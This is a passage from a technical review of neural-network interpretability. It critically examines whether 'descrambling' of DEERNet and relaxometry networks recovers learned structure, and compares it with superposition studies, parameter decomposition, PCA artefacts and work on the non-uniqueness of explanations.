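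Adler and colleagues found that a feature often has a code, a set of neurons that all perform the same calculation. For example, to detect that x₃ and x₆ are both true, every neuron in the code can compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Codes share neurons, but the resulting errors stay small as long as the codes overlap only slightly. They used these patterns to completely explain several small networks, most with a single hidden layer.

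Their approach depends on the original neuron coordinates, which descrambling gives up. The codes are visible because each neuron's weights have a clear sign. A rotation would blend the neurons in a code with neurons outside it and replace the pattern with a mixture of positive and negative numbers. For these networks, the matrix is readable before descrambling, not after, if we look for sets of neurons and ignore their order.

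### Parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues take apart the weights of the whole network at once. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, writes the weights as a sum of components, each of which may extend over several layers. It trains the components to meet three requirements:

- together they add up to the original weights;
- for any given input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output;
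- each component is simple, meaning that its matrices have few significant singular values.

For a given input, the method uses derivatives to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the highest-ranked components, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them to bring the result closer to the original output.

The three-feature layer's weight matrix has two rows and three columns, f₁, f₂ and f₃. Its SVD has at most two components, so it can't separate three features. The two gains are also equal here, which means the components aren't uniquely determined. Parameter decomposition can instead use three matrices, each containing one of the columns and zeros elsewhere. They add up to the original matrix, and an input with one feature needs only one of them.

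Braun and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of toy network where they had good reason to think they knew the right components. One was the network of Elhage and colleagues. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a true direction and the closest component averaged 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. The components were about 93% of the correct length.

Another network had one layer and computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function. To test the components, the researchers removed half of them at random. The output hardly changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they removed those too. Some components also contained part of a second function. The results for the two-layer network were similar but less clean, with more components that covered two functions.

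The method succeeded on superposition, shared neurons and computations that cross layers, which are the problems a rotation can't solve. But the researchers knew the answers in advance, and they often had to tune the method extensively before it found them. They say its 2025 form is suitable only for toy models because it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to settings. It also still depends partly on layers, because it measures simplicity one matrix at a time and may rate a computation as more complex when it is spread over two matrices. Descrambling takes little computation by comparison, and people have applied it to a network that chemists use.

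### Whether small signal-processing networks need any of this

A defender of descrambling can reply that these difficulties don't arise in networks like DEERNet, and the toy models give this reply some support. Elhage and colleagues found no superposition in networks without an activation function, which always stored the most important features in perpendicular directions, much as principal component analysis would. ReLU networks did the same when the features were dense. When two features occurred together but the layer had room for only one direction, the network stored their principal component.

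DEERNet's first layer seems to have spare capacity, since the 21 strongest of its matrix's 80 principal components account for nearly all of the matrix's norm. There is little reason for a layer to represent several features along each direction when it substantially uses only about a quarter of its directions.

The output side is less clear, because conditions there favour superposition. DEERNet produces densities at 256 distances from 80 hidden neurons, so if every distance counts as a feature, there are more features than dimensions. The training distributions have at most three peaks, so the density is close to zero at many distances. The final log-sigmoid function also suppresses negative sums, much as ReLU does in the toy models.

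But neighbouring distances tend to rise and fall together, because a peak covers several of them. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features favour principal components, sparse features favour superposition, and features that are both lead to a mixture. The small number of smooth patterns in DEERNet's second matrix suggests that correlation matters more here, but it isn't safe to assume either that the 256 distances are entirely separate features or that they are just points on a few smooth curves.

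Low rank also doesn't remove the problem of the activation function. The filters that Amey and colleagues found in the first layer are linear, so they describe what reaches the output only if tanh changes the signals very little, which depends on the size of the preactivations. If most are around 0.2, tanh is nearly linear and a rotation does almost no harm. If many are around 2, the descrambled waves interact before they reach the second layer, and describing the two matrices leaves out part of the network.

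The two-layer DEERNet has only two matrices, which limits how far a pattern can spread. But it is the least accurate of the plain networks that Worswick and colleagues compared, so the network best suited to descrambling lacks whatever the extra layers contribute.

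## How much of the recovered pattern comes from the network

A plot of a descrambled matrix combines the trained weights with the data given to the descrambler and the waves that the smoothness criterion supplies. Amey and colleagues wrote that their networks had "apparently invented" filters and polynomials, but these patterns may come partly from the data or the criterion. The formula P = TUᵀ can be used to separate the three contributions.

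### The descrambled matrix term by term

Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the waves from slowest to fastest, and u₁, u₂ and so on the principal components of the layer's signals from strongest to weakest. Descrambling puts each component on its wave, so P = t₁u₁ᵀ + t₂u₂ᵀ + ⋯, and multiplying by the weight matrix gives

PW = t₁(Wᵀu₁)ᵀ + t₂(Wᵀu₂)ᵀ + ⋯ + t_d(Wᵀu_d)ᵀ

Each term is the product of two lists of numbers. One list is a wave along the hidden side of the matrix. The other, along the input side, contains the weights that turn an input into one principal component.

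The waves don't depend on training, so whatever the network learned is in the input-side lists and in their order. (The data influence both, because the components depend on them.)

P also can't change how strongly the layer responds to an input, since a rotation preserves lengths and so ‖PWx‖ = ‖Wx‖. If x is a wave, the layer's gain at the wave's frequency is the same before and after descrambling. So we can find which frequencies a first layer lets through by taking the Fourier transform of each row of the raw matrix and adding up the squared magnitudes in each column of the result.

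The formula also applies to an untrained layer. If we fill W with random numbers and descramble it with white noise, its output patterns should become the same regular waves that Sule and colleagues found with a trained network. This is a deduction from the formula, not an experimental result.

The random matrix as a whole, however, would still look like noise. With 80 rows and 256 columns, its largest gain is only about 3.5 times its smallest, so all 80 waves contribute substantially, each paired with a random list on the input side. The interlocking waves in DEERNet's first matrix can therefore appear only if a few components account for most of the weights and the input patterns of those components are fairly regular.

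Descrambling an untrained layer with real data would produce weights that partly resemble the data, even though the data had never influenced the layer. Suppose that one pattern c, such as the average signal, dominates the data. The strongest output component of a layer with random weights W is then close to Wc, and its input pattern is roughly proportional to WᵀWc. For a layer of DEERNet's size, about 24% of that pattern's squared length lies along c, compared with 0.4% for a random pattern. A simple control is to descramble the same network before and after training, with the same inputs, and interpret only what has changed.

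### A two-layer network without an activation function

For a simplified network, we can write down the trained matrices and follow what descrambling does to them. Sule and colleagues borrow the model from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, who solved the training of a two-layer linear network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019). If the inputs are white and the starting weights are suitable, the trained matrices are

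W₁ = R L₁ Vᵀ and W₂ = U L₂ Rᵀ

Here V contains input patterns and U contains output patterns. Both come from the SVD of the matrix of average products between desired outputs and inputs, so the task determines them. L₁ and L₂ are diagonal matrices of gains. R is a rotation of the hidden layer that depends on the random starting weights.

The whole network computes W₂W₁ = U L₂L₁ Vᵀ, where R cancels. The output error therefore doesn't depend on R, so minimizing that error doesn't determine R.

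For white inputs, the principal components of the hidden signals are the output patterns of W₁, which here are the columns of R. With the gains sorted from largest to smallest, the descrambler is P = TRᵀ, and

PW₁ = T L₁ Vᵀ and W₂P⁻¹ = U L₂ Tᵀ

Descrambling replaces R, which arose by chance, with T, which came from the analyst, on both sides of the hidden layer. The learned parts (U, V and the gains) are unchanged, and the SVDs of the two raw matrices already contain them.

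As an example, suppose the task is to multiply one input by 9 and leave another as it is. Two training runs could end with these weights:

| | Rows of W₁ | Rows of W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First run | (2.4, −0.6) and (1.8, 0.8) | (2.4, 1.8) and (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Second run | (0, −1) and (3, 0) | (0, 3) and (−1, 0) |

In both runs, W₂W₁ has rows (9, 0) and (0, 1). Descrambling turns both versions of W₁ into the matrix with rows (2.12, 0.71) and (2.12, −0.71), apart from arbitrary signs. The first column is constant and the second alternates in sign. These patterns are unrelated to multiplying by 9, and they appear in both runs because they come from the descrambling criterion, which was the same for both.

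The result is different if we descramble the second layer according to its own outputs, which is how Sule and colleagues define the descrambler of a layer. The principal components of the outputs are the columns of U, so the descrambler is TUᵀ and

PW₂ = T L₂ Rᵀ

The waves are now on the output side, which was already in order, and the random rotation R is still on the hidden side. In DEERNet, this procedure would rearrange the distances and leave the hidden neurons scrambled. This may be why the descrambled second layer in the 2023 paper was hard to interpret. Amey and colleagues descrambled the input side of that layer, which is the scrambled side.

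### The waves in DEERNet's second matrix

In the linear model, the input patterns of the descrambled second matrix are exact sinusoids, because that matrix is U L₂ Tᵀ for any task. Amey and colleagues found slightly distorted sinusoids in DEERNet and attributed the distortion to imperfect training. It could also come from tanh, which changes the hidden signals so that their principal components no longer exactly match the input patterns of W₂.

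Their criterion for this layer makes the sinusoids even less informative, because it penalises roughness in the weights along the hidden side of W₂ as well as in the signals. With only the penalty on the weights, the descrambler would pair W₂'s own input patterns with waves, and the descrambled input patterns would be exact waves for any matrix, including a random one. The actual criterion is a compromise between the two penalties, so part of it favours the reported pattern.

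This leaves little evidence that the network uses frequency-division multiplexing. The principal components of any layer's signals are uncorrelated, so every layer can be said to carry several separate messages, and descrambling gives each message its own frequency.

Another observation about the same matrix holds up better. The weights for each output distance form a visible wave, which is faster for shorter distances. Descrambling a random second matrix would not produce this, because each row would mix many unrelated waves and look like noise. A visible wave means that the output at a given distance depends mainly on a few components of neighbouring rank. Weaker components have faster waves, so the outputs at shorter distances depend on weaker components of the hidden signals. This dependence is a property of the trained network and its data, and it doesn't require any hidden signal to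 oscillate.

We can restate the cube-root curve in the first matrix in the same way. One axis of that plot is the input frequency, a physical quantity, and the other is the hidden frequency, which is about half a component's rank. The curve therefore means that weaker components have higher-frequency input patterns, with the frequency rising roughly as the cube of the rank.

If we asked for the roughest possible signals instead, the strongest component would go to the fastest wave and the curve would reverse. The same network would then appear to convert slow inputs into fast hidden signals and fast inputs into slow ones. So the claim that DEERNet rescales frequencies depends on the criterion, but the relation between strength and input frequency does not.

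### Descrambling with noise

Replacing the data with white noise tests how much of a pattern depends on the signals. In one experiment, Sule, Spencer and Czaja descrambled DEERNet's first matrix with noise and recovered the band-pass filter but not the notch at zero frequency. However, descrambling with noise should give ΣVᵀ in the limit, and the 2023 paper by Sule and colleagues reports both the notch and the cubic curve in the Fourier transform of ΣVᵀ.

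These reports conflict, which may be partly because they define a notch differently. If a notch is a weak response to constant inputs, no choice of data can create or remove it, because P doesn't change the layer's gain at any input frequency. If it is a gap near zero on both axes of the plot, it also depends on which component comes first.

For example, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has a gain of 1 for constant inputs and 3 for alternating ones. In the first row of the following table, the constant part of the data has 10 times the amplitude of the alternating part. DEER signals have a similar imbalance, since much of the signal is a background that doesn't oscillate.

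| Data | Input pattern assigned to the constant hidden wave | Input pattern assigned to the alternating hidden wave |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly constant | Constant, gain 1 | Alternating, gain 3 |
| White noise | Alternating, gain 3 | Constant, gain 1 |

With the first data set, the layer looks like a filter that weakens constant signals. With noise, the same layer seems to swap constant and alternating signals. The layer's gains are 1 and 3 in both cases, and we could have read them from the raw matrix.

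Data made up of regular signals can also be white. Sule and colleagues consider pure oscillations with frequencies drawn uniformly from a suitable range. Each signal is regular, but averaging over the frequencies makes the values at different times uncorrelated. The descrambler therefore tends to the same limit as it does with noise, even though the layer is processing actual signals.

### Comparison with the DEER kernel

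The best place to look for learned structure is the input side of the matrix, which descrambling can't affect. Sule and colleagues compared the input patterns of DEERNet's raw first matrix with the DEER kernel. They scaled the singular vectors of both by their gains and took the Fourier transforms. Both plots contained similar streaks, roughly shaped like a cubic curve.

The comparison doesn't use a descrambler, so the criterion can't have produced this resemblance. The use of rank on the vertical axis doesn't matter either, because both plots use it. However, the agreement is visual, and the paper calls it only "qualitatively accurate".

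They also changed the power of distance in the kernel from three to four. The notch became narrower, which they say is consistent with a quartic curve being flatter than a cubic near the origin. This is useful evidence that the pattern depends on the physics. But the width of a notch measures the exponent only indirectly, so fitting the power of the curve for both kernels would have been a stronger test.

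The paper's theoretical explanation is less secure than the comparison. It models the input as x = Kz + σξ, where K is the kernel in matrix form, z is the distance distribution and ξ is noise. With non-white inputs, the linear model still works if the input autocorrelation matrix and the output–input matrix share the input patterns V, and the paper argues that they do.

Let C be the autocorrelation matrix of z. The input patterns would have to be eigenvectors of both KCKᵀ and KC²Kᵀ. This is guaranteed if C is a multiple of the identity, meaning that densities at different distances are uncorrelated and equally strong, but it is not generally true otherwise. For instance, if K has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) and C is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is at 22.5 degrees for the first matrix and about 13 degrees for the second.

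DEERNet's training data violate the condition, because densities at neighbouring distances are correlated. The linear model therefore only suggests that the first layer should contain patterns like the kernel's.

If it does, the first layer can be described more simply than as a combination of filters with a change of frequency. It splits a signal into patterns that the kernel can produce, and the second layer turns the amount of each pattern into a contribution to the distance distribution. Inverting the integral equation with an SVD works the same way. Sule and colleagues therefore interpret the first layer as part of the inversion, while Amey and colleagues call it signal preprocessing. Both descriptions can fit the same weights, because discarding the kernel's weak patterns may also remove most of the high-frequency noise.

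### Biexponential patterns in relaxometry networks

Sule and colleagues found another case of learned structure in networks for magnetic resonance relaxometry. After a radio pulse, the magnetisation of atomic nuclei decays at a rate that depends on their chemical surroundings. With two kinds of surroundings, the measured signal is

y(t) = c₁ exp(−t/τ₁) + c₂ exp(−t/τ₂) + noise

The four-layer ReLU networks had to estimate the decay times τ₁ and τ₂ from 64 samples of such a curve. One kind received the noisy curve twice, as a list of 128 numbers. Another received the noisy curve followed by a smooth reconstruction of it, which improves the estimates by 5 to 10%.

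In both kinds of network, the strongest input patterns of the raw first matrix looked like the training signals, and biexponential curves fit them. The two halves of each pattern were nearly identical when the input contained the same curve twice, but had clearly different shapes when the second half of the input was a smooth reconstruction. With very noisy training data, the patterns were noisier, and biexponential curves no longer fit the weaker ones.

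The coefficients c₁ and c₂ of the fitted curves could be negative, although they were always positive in the training data. The researchers infer that the first layer learned the general form of the signals rather than just storing examples. They also suggest that the more accurate network did better because it had learned a wider variety of curves.

The smoothness criterion does not produce these patterns, but the way networks are trained may explain much of them. In ordinary gradient descent, each training input adds a multiple of itself to every row of the first weight matrix. The total change to each row is therefore a linear combination of training inputs, whatever the network is learning to predict. Combinations of decaying curves look like decaying curves, possibly with negative coefficients.

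A good biexponential fit is also easy to obtain, because quite different mixtures of exponentials can produce almost the same curve. This is also why decay times are difficult to estimate. A good fit therefore doesn't establish that the network represents two exponentials. A useful control would be to train a network on the same curves with the decay times shuffled among them, so that it can't learn any relation between the two. If the patterns stayed the same, they would reflect the inputs and not how the network estimates decay times.

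(The same argument makes the kernel comparison less surprising. Apart from background and noise, every DEER signal is a combination of the kernel's own patterns, so gradient descent tends to write those patterns into the first matrix. According to Amey and colleagues, they trained DEERNet with scaled conjugate gradients, whose steps are also combinations of gradients.)

Descrambling did not help with the relaxometry networks. When Sule and colleagues descrambled a first layer with realistic data, they saw no clear pattern in its Fourier transform or its singular vectors. Descrambling with noise gave a much more readable result, because it recovered the input patterns already visible in the SVD of the raw matrix.

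Using real data may be an advantage of descrambling for DEERNet, where the strongest responses to the data happen to form a recognisable sequence. In the relaxometry network, arranging the weights by those responses made them harder to recognise, which counts against real data being a general advantage of the method.

### Descrambling a layer that is already in order

A convolutional layer is a useful test because the correct result is known. The layer applies the same filter at every position, so its neurons have a natural order that a good descrambler should preserve. According to the 2023 paper by Sule and colleagues, the descrambled matrix equals the original when the inputs are white and the filter moves one position at a time. They used this result to define a class of "interpretable" networks, which descrambling leaves unchanged.

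The proof assumes that the weight matrix is symmetric and that its waves are in the right order of strength. A smoothing filter meets both conditions. With weights (½, ¼, ¼) on a ring of three points, the gain is 1 for a constant signal and ¼ for the two one-cycle waves. The slowest wave is already the strongest, so doing nothing is an optimal choice.

The filter (1, −1, 0) does not meet them. It subtracts from each point the value of the next one, and its matrix has these rows:

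(1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1)

A constant input produces no output. For white inputs, the two one-cycle waves in the output each have a mean square of 3, and the constant has 0. The criterion puts the strongest component on the constant wave, so one of the one-cycle waves must move there, and the constant component, the weakest, must move to a one-cycle wave.

P therefore sends (1, 1, 1) to a signal whose entries add up to zero. The identity leaves (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so the claim that descrambling changes nothing fails here. Every reordering of the neurons also leaves (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so this example refutes the revised version's claim that the descrambler is a permutation. P can't be a reordering combined with sign flips either, because three entries of 1 or −1 can't add up to zero.

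Because the two one-cycle waves are equally strong, several descramblers are optimal. One of them gives a matrix with approximately these rows:

(0.71, −0.71, 0), (1.21, −0.21, −1), (0.21, −1.21, 1)

With the simple second derivative, descrambling lowers the score from 54 to 27, which makes the new matrix twice as good by the criterion's standard. But the new matrix obscures the pattern that was easy to see in the original, where each neuron subtracts one neighbour.

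The example applies to DEERNet because Amey and colleagues believe its first layer contains a filter that removes constant signals. If a network learned such a filter with its neurons already in perfect order, smoothness descrambling with white data would spoil that order. With real data, the outcome would depend on how strong the remaining background is in the layer's output. A smooth hidden signal is therefore a poor guide to whether neurons are in their natural order, at least for layers that respond mainly to change.

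### Oscillations that principal component analysis produces

Waves can also appear when the criterion doesn't select for them. Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that data without any oscillations can have oscillating principal components if the data are smooth or if similar patterns occur at different times or places. Dyer and Kording (2023), in a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, explain more generally that principal component analysis optimises a particular statistic of the data, and the result need not agree with the most intuitive reading of the data.

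A ring of four points shows how this happens. Suppose the signal is always a single bump, (1, 1, 0, 0), equally likely to start at any of the four points. The average product of two values then depends only on how far apart they are: ½ for a point with itself, ¼ for neighbours and 0 for opposite points. Any matrix of averages with this property has waves as its eigenvectors. In this case the eigenvalues are 1 for the constant, ½ each for the one-cycle cosine and sine, and 0 for the alternating wave. An analyst who looked only at these components might mistake the bump for an oscillation.

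The same effect occurs in lattice systems that look the same, on average, from every point. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, shows that the principal components of such systems correspond to waves on the lattice and that the eigenvalues are related to the Fourier transform of the sampled configurations. The waves follow from the symmetry, so the information about a particular system is in the eigenvalues.

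In descrambling, T creates the hidden waves directly, so they don't depend on any symmetry or smoothness in the data. But phantom oscillations might explain DEERNet's output polynomials, which appear without descrambling and have so far seemed the safest of the original findings.

The training distributions meet the conditions Shinn describes, since they contain smooth peaks that can occur in many places along the distance axis. The axis has two ends rather than forming a ring, so the components need not be exact sines and cosines, but each would typically still have one more zero crossing than the one before, as orthogonal polynomials do. The alternation between odd and even functions could have a similarly simple cause. If the signals have the same statistics when reflected about the middle of the range, every component whose strength differs from all the others must be either odd or even.

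On this explanation, the polynomials are a real property of the second matrix, but they reflect the library of distance distributions more than any method the network learned for inverting the integral. This would also answer a question Amey and colleagues left open, which is why the network uses Chebyshev polynomials. Training did not single them out, and many smooth libraries would lead to similar curves. One could test this hypothesis by training DEERNet on a different library. If all the peaks were in one half of the range, for example, the curves should be largely confined to that half.

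A wavelike component may still be meaningful, because some data do oscillate, including the signals that DEERNet's first matrix receives. But the phantom cases show that we can't infer an oscillation from the component's shape alone.

Other interpretability methods need similar controls. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated procedure rated the latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network has learned nothing about language, but it passes on some of the structure of the text it receives, just as a random first layer would retain a trace of the average DEER signal. The latents of a trained model may still be meaningful, but a high interpretability score is not enough to attribute a pattern to training, and neither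 is a smooth descrambled matrix.

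## Whether the explanation is unique

A descrambled matrix is more convincing if it stays the same when someone retrains the network, collects other data or uses different software. Amey and colleagues checked the effect of retraining with DEERNet, an ensemble of 100 networks that started from different random weights. They found the same interpretation for all 100, apart from circular shifts along the hidden dimension, overall signs and the phases of frequency components. They add that larger networks might use different strategies, although they had not seen this happen.

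They give no numerical measure of the agreement, and some of it was guaranteed because the smoothness criterion supplies the same hidden waves for every network. Agreement on the input-side patterns is more informative. If one pattern dominates the data, the strongest input-side patterns of two untrained networks of DEERNet's size would have a cosine of only about 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. If the trained networks agree much more closely than that, training must lead to similar weights from different starting points.

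However, a hundred consistent interpretations could all be wrong, because the networks share an architecture, a kind of training data and a descrambling criterion. A mistake in interpreting one matrix would carry over to the other 99.

### The free phase of each hidden wave

The 100 networks differ in the ways we should expect from the smoothness criterion. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency have the same penalty, so we can rotate the two into each other without changing the score. We can rotate each of DEERNet's 39 pairs by any angle, independently of the others. The constant and the alternating wave are unpaired, so only their signs are free.

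This freedom hardly affects the Fourier plot. Let a and b be the rows of weights that belong to the cosine and the sine of one frequency. The complex Fourier transform combines them into a − ib, up to a constant. Rotating the pair by an angle φ gives

a′ = a cos φ − b sin φ and b′ = a sin φ + b cos φ

and therefore

a′ − ib′ = e^(−iφ)(a − ib)

The factor e^(−iφ) has magnitude 1, so it shifts the phase of every entry in the row by the same amount without changing the entries' magnitudes.

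For example, the four-point cosine (1, 0, −1, 0) has a one-cycle Fourier coefficient of 2. Rotating it by 90 degrees gives (0, 1, 0, −1), with coefficient −2i, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71), with coefficient 1.41 − 1.41i. All three coefficients have magnitude 2. The 90-degree rotation is also a circular shift by one place. In general, a circular shift rotates every pair by an angle proportional to its frequency, and reversing the sign rotates every pair by 180 degrees. So all the differences that Amey and colleagues list come from the same freedom to rotate the pairs.

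The shape of a hidden signal depends on the phases. On a ring of eight points, cos θ + cos 2θ has a symmetric peak of height 2. Rotating only the faster pair gives cos θ + sin 2θ, which has a peak of 1.71 and a trough of −1.71. The two signals are equally smooth, so we can't interpret the position or height of a peak along the hidden dimension.

The magnitudes can change too. Changing the sign of b alone turns a − ib into a + ib, which exchanges the row for a frequency with the row for its negative. This can easily happen, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and each program has its own convention. Amey and colleagues plotted a "symmetrized" transform, which hides the exchange if they averaged the two rows.

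### Four descramblers for one matrix

Sule and colleagues tried three searches and an eigensolver on DEERNet's first layer, and got different descramblers (P) but similar descrambled weights (PW). This is probably because a descrambler has to place all 80 components, while a few strong ones account for nearly all of the weights. Moving a weak component therefore changes P visibly but has little effect on PW.

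These are the separate figures for the share of each matrix's norm outside the band of hidden frequencies from −10 to 10.

| Method | Relative norm outside the band |
|---|---|
| No descrambling | 0.786 |
| Search from the identity | 0.059 |
| Search from the wave basis | 0.054 |
| Search with DᵀD made diagonal | 0.076 |
| Eigensolver | 0.0097 |

Sule and colleagues describe the descrambled values as less than 5%, but all three searches exceed that. (The raw value is not surprising. With neurons in random order, about 74% of the sum of squares should lie outside the band, because 59 of the 80 waves do.)

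The spread among the methods probably reflects unfinished searches, not several equally good explanations. We can calculate how little an unfinished search may lose. If it mixes two components of strengths λ₁ and λ₂ by an angle φ, the score rises by

(λ₁ − λ₂)(ω₂ − ω₁) sin²φ

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the penalties of the waves they belong on. With penalties of 4 and 16, exchanging components of strengths 10 and 1 costs 108, while exchanging components of strengths 1.01 and 1.00 costs only 0.12.

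### Components of nearly equal strength

A small gap between strengths also makes a component sensitive to the choice of inputs. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a limit on how far eigenvectors can move when a matrix changes slightly. Sule and colleagues apply it to all n components of a layer at once. If Σ is the true autocorrelation matrix of the preactivations and Σ_N is its estimate from N inputs, the signs of the components can be chosen so that

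‖U_N − U‖ ≤ 2^(3/2) √n ‖Σ_N − Σ‖ / δ

Here δ is the smallest gap between the strengths of neighbouring components, and each norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

For 80 neurons and an error of 0.01 in the autocorrelation matrix, the bound is about 2.5 if the smallest gap is 0.1, and 253 if it is 0.001. Two sets of 80 components are never more than about 12.6 apart when their signs are chosen suitably, so only the first bound restricts them. For any number of neurons, the bound is useful only if the smallest gap is more than twice the error.

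Collecting more data helps slowly because the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. Resolving a gap 100 times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many inputs.

This bound is pessimistic for strong components because it applies the smallest gap in the layer to all of them. Yu and colleagues also give a bound for a single component that depends only on the gaps to its neighbours. With an error of 0.01 and a gap of 0.1, the component can turn by at most about 11.5 degrees, even if dozens of weaker components are nearly tied. The single-component bound is not very loose either. In one of their examples, the sine of the true angle is half of what the bound allows.

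Their theorem also covers groups of components. If a group is well separated from the rest, the space it spans is stable, even when the individual directions inside it are not. In descrambling, the second and third components share the one-cycle waves, so a near tie between them only changes the pair's free phase. A near tie between the third and fourth components is more serious because it mixes one-cycle waves with two-cycle waves, which changes the magnitudes in the plot.

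For the same reason, the total over a band of frequencies can be more reliable than any single row. The out-of-band norm in the table is stable as long as there is a clear gap between the 21st and 22nd components. Amey and colleagues' cubic curve requires more than this gap, since it follows the order of the components from one frequency to the next. Listing the component strengths beside the Fourier plot would let readers see which rows to trust.

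### The analyst's choices

Collecting more data doesn't settle which kind of data to use. One laboratory might descramble DEERNet with the simulated training library and another with its own measurements, in which long distances or strong backgrounds are more common. As each added more data, their autocorrelation matrices would converge to different limits. The comparison of DEERNet's data with white noise showed that such a difference can change which input pattern goes with which hidden wave.

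Analysts can differ even more in their choice of criterion, which Amey and colleagues leave "entirely at the user's discretion". For example, maximizing the diagonal sum turns the earlier matrix, with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3), into one with rows (6.8, 2.4) and (2.4, 8.2), in which each output mainly follows the input at the same position. With smoothness as the criterion and white data, the rows are about (1.41, 7.78) and (7.07, 3.54), so the layer seems to exchange its two inputs. But this apparent exchange depends on the arbitrary sign of the alternating wave, and reversing that sign swaps the rows and removes it.

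On a ring, the simple second derivative and the Fourier version have the same exact minimisers because they put the waves in the same order. If the hidden positions instead form a line with free ends, the waves are cosines with 0, 1, 2 and more half-cycles, each with a different penalty. The phases are then fixed, and only the signs are left undetermined. This would make descrambling closer to unique, but only by fixing a convention, without adding any information about the network.

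Analysts can also agree on the matrix but disagree about what it does, as Amey and Sule and their colleagues do about DEERNet's first layer. A better optimiser wouldn't settle this disagreement.

### Rotations that the data cannot determine

Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. Rotations classically prevent this in factor analysis, a method that explains observations by a smaller number of hidden causes. Researchers often assume that these causes are uncorrelated Gaussian variables with equal variance, and rotating such variables gives new ones with the same distribution. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes this as the indeterminacy of factor rotation, which no amount of data can resolve.

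If the signals aren't Gaussian, the data may determine the rotation, though not through their second moments. Suppose two independent sources each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability. The four possible signals are the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). Rotating them by 45 degrees moves them to (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The coordinates have mean squares of 1 and no correlation both before and after the rotation, so the smoothness score is the same. But the average fourth power of a coordinate rises from 1 to 2. At an angle θ it is 1 + sin²(2θ), so minimising it recovers the original axes. For Gaussian signals of the same strength, the average is 3 at every angle, so it can't identify the axes.

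Independent component analysis generalises this approach. It looks for the rotation that makes the signals as independent as possible, which in practice means as far from Gaussian as possible. *σ-PCA* (2023) states that independent component analysis can recover independent sources from a linear mixture if at most one of them is Gaussian. Principal component analysis relies on differences in variance to fix a rotation. If the sources were mixed by something other than a rotation, the principal components generally won't be the sources.

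A descrambling criterion could assume independence, but this is doubtful for DEERNet because the densities at neighbouring distances rise and fall together. Independent components also come in no particular order, so they would not produce a Fourier plot like the one Amey and colleagues interpreted.

Identification is even harder when the mixing is nonlinear. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that methods that don't use labels cannot give each underlying source its own coordinate without assumptions about both the model and the data. For two or more independent sources with a density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new coordinate depends on every source while the overall distribution stays the same. One way is to reshape each source into a Gaussian, rotate the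 Gaussians and reshape them back. The test with fourth powers fails here because reshaping can give any source a Gaussian distribution.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick good models without labels. Their theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that the right assumptions can exploit. For instance, *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) removes the rotation by assuming that the connections between sources and observations are sparse.

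These theorems concern sources that nobody can observe, whereas an analyst who descrambles a network knows all of its weights and signals. The comparison still helps us judge the smoothness criterion. Whether sources are independent, or affect only a few observations each, is a fact about the process that produced the data. Training doesn't give hidden neurons an order, so there is no corresponding fact about their smooth order. Smoothness therefore selects one description of the layer, but we can't say that it recovers the true one.

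### Different mechanisms for the same behaviour

The alternative explanations so far have mostly been different coordinates for the same computation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for explanations that contradict one another. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively.

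One approach was to look for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that produce the right outputs when the rest of the network is removed. This search found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Interpreting the neurons in each circuit as logic gates then gave an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. In a match, changing a step in the algorithm had to have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. After discarding matches that a broader match already covered, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

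As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had only one circuit interpretation.

Apart from added noise, XOR has only four input cases, so it barely constrains the mechanism. The number of explanations fell as a network of fixed size had to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four gates. DEERNet has to use 80 hidden neurons to produce 256 outputs from noisy signals, which probably excludes many mechanisms that would work for a toy task. But this doesn't guarantee that only one remains. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

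Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Descrambling can meet this standard without being unique. For example, two descramblers that differ only in phase lead to the same predictions, so there is no need to choose between them. The rival circuits that Méloux and colleagues describe also give the same outputs, but they differ in which neurons matter, so they lead to different predictions about what would happen if someone changed those neurons.

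Similar problems appear in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families, and also finds that more than one group can be sufficient for the same behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tests how the analyst's choices affect the circuit found, by varying seven defensible ones. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they can't simply be the same mechanism described in different coordinates.

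### Random seeds in sparse autoencoders

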